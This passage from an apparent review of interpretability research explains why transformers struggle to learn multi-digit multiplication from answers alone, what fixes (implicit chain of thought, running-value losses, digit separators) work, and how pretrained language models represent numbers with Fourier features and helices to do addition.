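| Column k | Products | Column sum sₖ | Carry in | Running value ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 × 8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Reading the digits from column 3 back to column 0 gives 4042.

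Multiplying two four-digit numbers involves 16 products of single digits. Columns 0 to 6 contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of these products, and column 7 receives only a carry. Column 3 uses all eight input digits directly, and for 9999 × 9999 its products and incoming carry add up to 350.

The columns further left also depend on everything to their right, through the carries, but the highest digits are easy to estimate. For example, 8331 × 5015 lies between 8,000 × 5,000 and 9,000 × 5,100, so its eight-digit answer must begin with 4. The lowest digits are easy because they depend on only a few inputs. A middle digit depends on many inputs and cannot be determined from a rough estimate of the answer's size.

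Qiu and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer on multiplying five-digit numbers. It always got the units digit right and got the highest digit right 91% of the time. It got the middle digits right about 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

### Removing the written steps gradually

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained two copies of a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Both copies read and wrote numbers with the units digit first. One copy learned from questions and answers alone, while the other learned by implicit chain of thought, a method that starts with written steps in the training examples and gradually removes them.

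For 47 × 86, the written steps would be 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3760, along with running totals. After each epoch, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The finished network got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps.

The network trained without written steps got about 1% of problems right. It did no better on its training problems, so it had not memorised them. About 81% of its individual digits were correct, so it had learned part of the task. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not help, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads also stayed at about 1%.

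The first copy's success proves that suitable weights exist for this architecture, but ordinary training didn't find them. A model with two layers and four heads was the smallest in which Bai and colleagues got implicit chain of thought to work, and multiplying four-digit numbers was the simplest case in which it succeeded and ordinary training failed.

### What the successful network computes

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the change in the logits to find out which input digits each answer digit depends on. In the successful network, each answer digit responded to the input digits that should affect it, but in the ordinary network, the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the earlier input digits.

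They then trained linear probes to predict ĉₖ at the position where the network predicts cₖ, using second-layer activations taken between the attention heads and the MLP. The probes' errors were much smaller on the successful network. This difference matters more than either probe's score alone, because ĉₖ is fairly easy to approximate. If all the digits are random, a linear regression on the digits explains 83% of the variance in the sum for column 3. But the network needs the exact value, since an error of 1 changes the answer.

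The attention patterns suggest how the network combines the products. In the first layer, each head attends to two digits at a time, usually one from each number, and stores information about that pair at the current position. It does this at many positions, including some unrelated to the pair. In the second layer, heads at the answer positions retrieve the pairs needed for each answer digit.

For column 2, for example, the network needs a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, plus the carry from the columns to the right.

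1. While reading b₀, the first layer attends to a₂ and b₀.
2. While reading b₂, one head attends to a₁ and b₁, and another to a₀ and b₂.
3. At the position of c₀, one head attends to a₁ and b₀, and another to a₀ and b₁. Column 2 needs these two pairs for its carry.
4. When the network predicts c₂, second-layer heads attend to these three positions, among others.

Bai and colleagues found similar patterns for all eight answer digits. The patterns are averages over 1,000 test problems, and the study does not report blocking or patching these connections. This evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence for the circuits in modular addition.

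The heads do not multiply the digits. If a head puts a share α of its attention on aᵢ and the rest on bⱼ, its output is approximately

α·A + (1 − α)·B,

where A and B are the vectors it copies for the two digits. The hundred possible outputs form ten clusters of ten points, one cluster for each value of aᵢ, and every cluster has the same shape as the arrangement of the clusters themselves. Mathematicians call a set built in this way a Minkowski sum. Each point identifies a pair of digits, but a later component still has to turn the pair into a product, and the study does not trace how.

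Just before the output, the successful network arranges the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, with 2 opposite 7, 4 opposite 9, and so on. A digit's position therefore gives its parity and its remainder when divided by 5, which together identify it. The ordinary network's activations have no obvious shape.

The prism consists of Fourier features like those in modular addition. Six terms (a constant, a sine and cosine for each of the periods 10 and 5, and an alternating sign for odd and even) explained a median of 99% of the variance in the final activations and 84% in the input vectors for the digits. However, six terms would be expected to explain 56% of the variance even in ten random values. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit after adding the remaining frequencies, but any ten numbers would give that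 result.

### Rewarding the running value

Under ordinary training, the losses for each digit show that the network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost immediately and c₂ later, but never learned c₃ to c₆. Those four digits were soon the only ones still producing non-negligible gradients, yet their losses stopped falling. The 12-layer network followed the same pattern.

One likely reason training fails is that partial progress on a middle digit improves the network's predictions very little. Suppose a network has computed the carry into column 3 and three of the column's four products. Its best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true for 27% of random digit pairs. With two or more products missing, its guesses are even less accurate. Parity presents a similar obstacle, except that a partial solution doesn't improve predictions at all.

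Bai and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss. They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉₖ at the position for cₖ. If zₖ is a readout's prediction, the new loss is

usual loss + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²,

where the average covers both heads and all eight columns, and λ sets the weight of the added term. The two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps. It still learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ first, then c₂, c₃, c₄ and c₆, and finally c₅. Its attention patterns were similar to those of the network trained with disappearing steps, except that one head attended to all the digits it needed at once.

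This experiment is much stronger evidence than the probe alone, because it shows that training can succeed when it directly rewards an intermediate quantity that the ordinary network lacked. But to predict ĉₖ, the network must find the right digits wherever they are in the input, and it must also multiply and add them correctly. The added loss trains both skills at once, so we can't tell from this experiment which one was the obstacle. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

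### Putting a space between the digits

A much simpler change, putting spaces between the digits, can also work. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million products of numbers up to 9999. They compared a format with the digits run together, in which 123 × 456 was written as "0123*0456=00056088", with one that had a space between each digit and the next. The network had to give the answer directly, highest digit first.

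Three runs with spaces, each starting from different random weights, reached 89%, 80% and 78% exact accuracy, while a single run without spaces reached 1%. When Satariyan and colleagues let the network write out its working, it reached 100% after 13,000 training steps, compared with the 100,000 they used for direct answers.

The networks trained with spaces learned the digits from the outside in. Columns 0 and 7 came first, then 1 and 6, then 2 and 5, and the two middle columns last. In the run without spaces, the middle columns never converged.

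Satariyan and colleagues suggest that spaces between digits help because the network can use their positions to work out the next digit. A transformer predicts each token at the position of the token before it. If the digits run together, the position of one answer digit must represent that digit and also predict the next one, whereas a space has no digit of its own to represent. However, spaces also give the network more positions at which to compute, and may help it line up the columns. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet tested these explanations against each other, for example by putting spaces only in the answer or using a different separator.

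### The carry as a position on a ring

The activations at these spaces show how the network represents carries. Satariyan and colleagues reduced the activations at the space before the column 3 digit to two dimensions. After the fourth layer, the points formed a ring ordered by the size of the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the ring was gone and the points were grouped by answer digit.

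Problems with few carries fill less of these rings. No column in 1021 × 1022 produces a carry, and problems like it occupy only short arcs. In 5176 × 9739, seven columns receive a carry, and problems like it form nearly complete rings. The difference arises because harder problems contain a wider range of carry values, and it doesn't mean that the network represents carries differently in them.

To check whether the network uses this information, Satariyan and colleagues patched activations between pairs of problems with different carries into the same column. They chose pairs whose column sums were as close as possible, and usually identical. Suppose the products in column 3 add up to 57 in both problems, but the incoming carry is 10 in one and 5 in the other. The totals are then 67 and 62, so the correct digits are 7 and 2. If the space before that digit holds the carry, copying its activation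 from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 7 to 2.

For column 3, with carries of 10 and 5, this worked in 46% of cases when Satariyan and colleagues patched the space position after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Patching any other single position at those layers had almost no effect. Patching after the sixth and last layer always transfers the other problem's answer, so they treated it only as a check on the method.

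The patch worked only when the problems were matched. When Satariyan and colleagues patched every layer in a test on column 4, matched pairs produced the expected digit in 85–95% of cases. Inserting an average over unmatched problems instead produced it in about 10% of cases, no better than chance, because that patch changed the column sum along with the carry.

The researchers also varied the difference between the two carries. For columns 1, 2, 3 and 7, the network's digit nearly always shifted by the expected amount. For columns 4 to 6, it did so only some of the time. The network seems to work out the carry into column 4 at the space for column 5, which also needs that carry and comes earlier because the highest digit comes first. After the third and fourth layers, patching column 5's space changed the column 4 digit as expected in 36–39% of cases, while patching column 4's own space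 had no effect.

Because the paired problems have the same column sum, these tests can't distinguish a network that stores the carry from one that stores the whole running value, ĉₖ. In the example, the patch could be replacing a carry of 10 with 5 or a running value of 67 with 62. Satariyan and colleagues point out that pairs whose column sums end in different digits would settle the question. They also have not identified the heads that move the carry from one space to another or determined how the network calculates it.

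The networks' remaining mistakes were mostly in columns 3 and 4, and nearly all were off by 1. A carry that is wrong by 1 would produce such an error. A slight rotation of the answer digit's representation would too, because this network, like those trained on modular addition, places the digits on a circle.

### Is distance the problem?

Bai and colleagues concluded that ordinary training does not lead transformers to learn the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires. The experiment with spaces makes it unlikely that distance itself is the obstacle. Adding spaces almost doubled the number of tokens between an answer digit and the inputs it depends on, yet accuracy rose, even though the model trained with the ordinary loss and no written steps. Only one run used the format without spaces, which makes the comparison less convincing.

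A test by Qiu and colleagues also suggests that the distance between digits does not explain the failure. Their one-layer network multiplied five-digit numbers by multipliers with only two non-zero digits. It got 5.2% of the answers right when those two digits were adjacent, as in 00034, and 16.8% when they were at opposite ends, as in 30004.

The difference lies in how much the partial products overlap. For 30004, the network must combine two partial products only in columns 4 and 5, and its accuracy fell below 50% only on those two digits. For 00034, they overlap in columns 1 to 5, and accuracy was below 50% on all five. The number of products that share a column therefore seems to matter more than how far apart the digits are.

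Depth may matter too, although the evidence conflicts. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article, presents Bai and colleagues' result as a failure of standard training, even with added layers. But Qiu and colleagues report that while their one-layer network scored 0% on five-digit multiplication in either digit order, a deeper network trained without written steps reached 79.1% accuracy when it wrote the highest digit first and 99.9% when it wrote the units first. Bai and colleagues also cite an earlier model with 2 billion parameters that levelled off at 95%.

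Bai and colleagues used a fixed set of 80,800 problems, while Qiu and colleagues generated each digit at random. The networks also differed in size and learning rate, and nobody has tested which difference explains the conflicting results. Qiu and colleagues report training on only 5,000 batches of 64 problems, which is surprisingly little for such high accuracy, so their result needs replication.

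The evidence supports a narrower diagnosis than the usual one. Transformers often fail to learn the middle digits from answers alone, because each of these digits combines many products and combining only some of them barely improves the prediction. Rewarding the model for tracking the running value, gradually removing written steps, and adding spaces can each overcome this, and greater depth may too.

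### Multiplication as a local calculation

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects this diagnosis. Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line and having a transformer process the whole line at once, rather than from multiplication itself. In long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring digits.

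Wei supports the argument with a network that works in binary on a two-dimensional grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢ·bⱼ. At each step, the values move diagonally towards the first column, where they accumulate. Each cell in that column keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next cell. Every update uses only a cell and its immediate neighbours.

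For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, all four products are 1, and the first column changes as follows.

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 1001 in binary, or 9.

Wei trained a neural cellular automaton, a network that repeatedly applies the same rule to every cell, to carry out these steps. It had 321 parameters and trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits. It then got every tested product right for numbers of up to 4,096 bits, with 50 random pairs tested at each of the longer lengths. None of the transformers discussed above generalized nearly as far beyond its training lengths.

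However, this network had a much easier task than those transformers. Its input grid already contained every digit product, with products belonging to the same column grouped together. The ordinary transformer failed to learn to find and combine the right pairs. An extra input signal also showed whether each cell's value was odd or even, which is most of what the network needs to find a remainder after division by 2.

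Training supplied the intermediate states as well. Wei took a random problem, ran the correct procedure for a random number of steps, and trained the network to predict the next step, so the network did not have to learn a procedure from questions and answers alone. This is closer to training a transformer on written steps than to the ordinary training that failed. The network also gets more steps for longer problems, as a model that writes out its work does. It used 4,106 steps for 4,096 bits.

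Wei gave the same grid and training to small transformers and several other architectures. None worked beyond the training lengths, although Wei reports that all predicted single steps perfectly. That claim is hard to accept for one architecture, which processes each cell in isolation and so has no information about what a neighbouring cell will pass on. The comparison still suggests that a local rule is easier to repeat reliably on larger grids. It doesn't explain why Bai and colleagues' transformers could not learn products of a fixed length.

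Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The highest bit of a product can still depend on the lowest bits of the inputs, but Wei does not count a dependency as long-range if the information travels one cell at a time. Wei is right that the range depends on the layout and on the number of steps available. The experiment does not show that any layout makes multiplication easy to learn for a network that sees only inputs and answers. It also covers only binary numbers, and Wei notes that decimal carries may require a more elaborate encoding.

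### How current language models multiply

The best large models avoid the failures of small networks, even when they answer directly. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 products of four-digit numbers, with ten solved examples and no written steps. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3% right, GPT-5.5 98.5% and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0%. Others did much worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 at 71.8% and GPT-5.2 at 33.2%.

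These figures are not a reliable ranking. Baherwani and colleagues reached the models through outside providers and could not control how the providers ran them. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored 90.6%. They also forced most of the models to begin with the answer, but could not do this for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2. The scores also do not show how the models learned to multiply, since their training may have included many written calculations.

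Smaller models may rely partly on memory when they answer directly. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models on small products. The smallest models did clearly better on products that occur more often in a large collection of web text. In larger models, accuracy depended more on whether the calculation involved a carry, as we would expect if they were calculating.

Written reasoning makes a large difference on harder problems. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested several models at different reasoning settings and counted an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right.

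| Model | Multiplication accuracy, least reasoning | Multiplication accuracy, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

All four models are from 2025. The lower figures are with reasoning off, except for GPT-5, which was set to "minimal" reasoning and may still have written some reasoning steps.

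Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured how accuracy falls as arithmetic load increases. Arithmetic load is the total number of digits in both numbers times the number of non-zero digits. Two four-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 8 × 8 = 64, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a load of 100. With ordinary typed numbers, GPT-5.4 fell to 50% accuracy at a load of about 69, and Grok 4.20 at about 70.

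Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes up to a load of 100 and began to fail only at about 360, the load of multiplying two ten-digit numbers with a zero in each. It produced at least ten times as much output as the other models and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. The extra written work probably explains much of its lead, but Balter and colleagues did not test the model with less of it.

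In an informal check updated in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* asked models to compute seven products, ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right. Seven problems are too few to establish general accuracy, and a model may have seen the answer to a product as distinctive as the last one.

A model that can run code still has to call the tool and copy the result correctly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on addition with numbers of up to 100 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy stayed close to 100% as the numbers grew. It made its few errors when it failed to use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

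## Numbers and addition in pretrained language models

The small networks in the previous sections learned arithmetic from arithmetic problems, but a language model learns mostly from ordinary text, where numbers appear as dates, prices, page numbers and so on. Many models also give every number up to a few hundred its own token, so each number starts out as an arbitrary symbol, as in modular addition. Before the first layer, everything such a model represents about 12 is in the token's embedding, the vector it looks up for 12.

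### Rough size and last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of unseen sums right. To track how its prediction changed from layer to layer, they applied the model's output weights to the residual stream after each of its 48 layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct answer.

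For "Put together 15 and 93", some components raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The MLP in layer 33, for example, favoured even numbers. A Fourier transform of the scores showed slow waves, with periods of up to 520, and strong fast waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A slow wave is too broad to separate 107 from 108, and a wave of period 10 peaks equally at 98, 108 and 118, but the slow and fast waves combined single out 108.

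Zhou and colleagues then removed the slow or fast waves from the components' outputs. The table shows the accuracy that remained.

| Components changed | Slow waves removed | Fast waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Removing low-frequency components from the MLPs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but it still got the last digit right. Removing high-frequency components from attention caused errors smaller than 6. So the MLPs mainly determine the size of the answer, and attention mainly determines the last digit.

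The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it didn't develop these waves. Its accuracy reached only 94.44%, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2 reached 53.95% from random weights. With fixed pretrained embeddings and all other weights trained from random values, it reached 100% in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings are enough to make the task easy, but the experiment doesn't show that their waves are the reason, because the embeddings also contain other information about numbers.

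### A helix for each number

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They proposed that the activation for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix times the list

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with a cosine and a sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

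The first entry places the number on a line, and each pair places it on a circle. For example, 37 is in the same place as 7 and 97 on the circle of period 10, and at 133° on the circle of period 100. A line and one circle together make a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalized helix.

To test this, they ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's activation with one fitted for a, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. They compared the helix with the true activation and with other nine-number summaries, including one that used the nine principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. The table gives the rise at each method's best layer.

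| Replacement | a + b | a − 23 | 1.5 × a | Solve x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 8.34 | 7.45 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 7.05 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 | 6.52 | 4.85 | 4.34 |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 6.16 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 2.93 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the true activation, and most of that comes from the circles. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order has no such effect. But the helix recovers only 68% when the model solves x − a = 0, which only requires repeating a. The activations must therefore contain information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

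In GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, addition proceeds in three stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied individual neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts when they left 1% of the MLP neurons working normally and fixed the rest at their averages. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

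"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concluded that the models use the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles. However, its experiments couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices representing a and b into one for a + b. Any method that produces the answer in the model's usual number format would give the same final helix, so the rotation is still a hypothesis. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

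### Rotation or rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found a sparse set of important MLP neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as an operand within a certain range or a result with a certain remainder. The neuron raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron computes the sum, but their combined effect gives the right answer the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

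When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. They also examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and found that such neurons were the main source of its accuracy from early in training. They saw no sign that the model first used another method.

A neuron that reads a helix can look exactly like one of these rules of thumb. The wave cos(2π(a − 8)/10) equals 1 if a ends in 8, 0.81 if it ends in 7 or 9, and at most 0.31 otherwise, so a neuron that switches on above 0.5 responds to numbers ending in 7, 8 or 9. If a neuron switches on when a wave with period 100 and a peak at 50 exceeds 0.8, it responds to two-digit numbers from 40 to 60. The two accounts can therefore match on single neurons and still differ on whether the neurons' contributions form an organised calculation.

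Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is compatible with both. It used attribution graphs, which use an approximation of the model to trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Zhou and colleagues found the same division between size and last digit. But the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 resembles an entry in a memorised addition table.

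Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced, down to individual neurons, how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle find the answer by moving six places round.

Patching shows this in both directions. To find where to patch, the researchers trained a small set of directions in the residual stream until swapping the activation along them changed the answer as expected. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Inserting the result of a months question into an addition prompt produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. The model also answered some months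 questions wrong after computing the correct sum. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still produced the right sum (here 30) in 63% of cases.

The addition happens mostly in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 important neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

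Individually, some of these neurons look like rules of thumb. In questions about hours, one neuron multiplies two signals, one that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5 and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Each neuron's output is also an arrow on the circle for its period, and the arrows in a group add up to one that points to the answer's remainder after division by that period. For 18 + 4, the total points to 0 on the circle of period 2 and to 2 on the circles of periods 5, 10 and 20, which are the correct remainders for 22. Switching off the two period-2 neurons shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

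For this layer of this model, the two accounts mostly describe different levels. Single neurons detect patterns, and together they construct a position on several circles. The results count against a completely unordered collection of rules, since the model first forms a sum and later converts it. But they don't confirm the clock formula, because nobody has checked whether the neurons' products follow the trigonometric identities. Other information probably matters too, since the researchers had to amplify the circular features tenfold to steer the model's answers.

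### Periodic peaks without readable remainders

A Fourier peak on its own is weak evidence that a model represents remainders. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of every system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a fixed vector. The same peaks appeared in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text. People's preference for round numbers would produce such a pattern.

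To find out what the peaks mean, they trained several networks of roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then fitted linear probes to predict n mod T from the embedding of n, for n from 0 to 999. They report κ, which is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect probe. With ten possible remainders, an accuracy of 55% gives a κ of 50%.

For remainders after division by 10, κ was 85% for a transformer and 78% for Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network. κ was near 0 for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, even though the LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer.

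Fu and colleagues prove that this can happen by using embeddings that consist of a single number:

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋.

With T = 2 and A = 1, the first six embeddings for two values of B are as follows.

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both rows, the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even ones, so the Fourier peak at period 2 is the same. In the first row, a cutoff at 0.5 separates odd from even. In the second, odd and even numbers alternate along the line. A linear probe can use only one cutoff, so its best accuracy is 60% for the numbers 0 to 9 and 50.1% for 0 to 999. The theorem extends this to any period. However large the peak, there are embeddings from which no linear probe can predict the remainder after division by the period much better than chance.

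The theorem also states that no linear probe can beat chance without any Fourier power at a period. This holds for fully fitted logistic regression, the kind of linear probe that Fu and colleagues used, but it is slightly too strong for linear probes in general. For example, if the even numbers 0, 2 and 4 have embeddings 0, 0 and 3, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 all have embedding 1, there is no power at period 2, yet a cutoff at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly as even or odd.

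In real embeddings, the distance between groups matters relative to the spread within each group. On the researchers' measure of this, the LSTM's score was about one hundredth of the transformer's. They warn that earlier studies, including the ones on addition modulo 113 and on GPT-2-XL, inferred too much from Fourier peaks. But both of those studies also removed the waves behind the peaks and found that performance fell, which would not happen if the models did not use them.

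### What in the text teaches remainders

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text or limited how much of it the transformer could use at once. All versions of the model had nearly the same Fourier peaks, but their probe scores differed widely.

| Change during training | κ for remainders after division by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
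| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Numbers cannot interact | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

The random draws kept each number's frequency, so frequency alone can produce the peaks. The model learns to represent remainders only from numbers in context. The surrounding words help, probably because some, like "about" in "about 250", often go with round numbers. Other nearby numbers and longer passages also help.

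The model learned some remainders better than others. In the unchanged run, κ was 96.1% for division by 2 and 63.5% for division by 5, but near 0 for 3, 7 and 9. It was lower for 5 than for 10, although a number's last digit determines both remainders. A linear probe for 5 has to group numbers ending in 1 with those ending in 6, which is difficult if their embeddings are far apart.

The effect of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, depended on the architecture. Muon outperformed the more common AdamW for the transformer (85.4% against 72.1%) and Gated DeltaNet (77.8% against 69.7%), but did slightly worse for Mamba-2 (76.7% against 80.1%). The LSTM did no better with 4 layers than with 12. When Fu and colleagues added each LSTM layer's input to its output, as in a transformer's residual stream, κ rose to 39% for division by 10 and 85% for division by 2.

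The peaks and probe scores grew smoothly during pretraining, without the sudden change seen in grokking. In eight published models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, κ was at least 98% for division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, only the largest model, DeepSeek-V3, scored well above chance, at 84%.

### Learning remainders from sums alone

A network can also learn remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, with each group of three digits as one token. Probes for the remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in both runs with each optimizer. When every number and sum fitted into one token, the probes stayed near chance, and the Fourier peaks changed with the optimizer and the random seed. Only one of the two AdamW runs generalized, and it did so after a delay.

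When numbers are split into several tokens, the sum of their last tokens can wrap around. In 1,700 + 2,600 = 4,300, the last tokens are 700 and 600, and the last token of the answer is 300, so the network has to add modulo 1,000. Nothing wraps around when every sum is below 1,000 and fits in one token. This explains why GPT-2-XL had no fast waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from random weights, since all their sums were single tokens.

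Two further experiments support the explanation. On sums of six-digit numbers, a network learned remainders when each token held three digits, but not when most numbers were a single token. The number base also affected which remainders it learned. In base 10, it learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance.

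Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of each base. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 doesn't split this way. The explanation fits the results, but they cover only three bases, and a network adding in base 16 still has to get the parity of the last digit right.

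It is less clear how much readable remainders help with arithmetic. On sums of six- and nine-digit numbers, the model pretrained on unchanged text learned faster than the one pretrained with random numbers. But the two models differ in everything that depends on training on numbers in context, not just in their embeddings.

### Precise numbers, approximate sums

Pretraining on text usually gives a model very precise representations of individual numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) fitted a probe that matches embeddings to a table of sines and cosines. Because a model has only one embedding for each number, they tested the probe on numbers left out of the fitting. It identified the exact number almost every time in nearly all models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and scored 0 when they shuffled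 the embeddings. It also did better than the linear regression used in earlier work.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which is not among the systems that Fu and colleagues list. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Accurate addition therefore does not require clear waves in the embeddings.

Imprecise embeddings explain some errors. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only the number 4 could be an operand in the addition test. It would be expected in about 0.4% of problems but appeared in 4.6% of the errors. Subtraction showed no such excess. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

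The size of a sum seems to be harder to get right than its last digit. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-J made a mistake, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases, compared with 73% for Phi-2 and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A dropped carry would also cause such errors, so they don't show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use Fourier features. Models can overcome this imprecision even when they answer in a single forward pass. In tests by Kadlčík and colleagues with both numbers below 500, error rates in the OLMo 2 family fell from 22% at 1 billion parameters to 0.05% at 32 billion, and Phi 4 made almost no errors.

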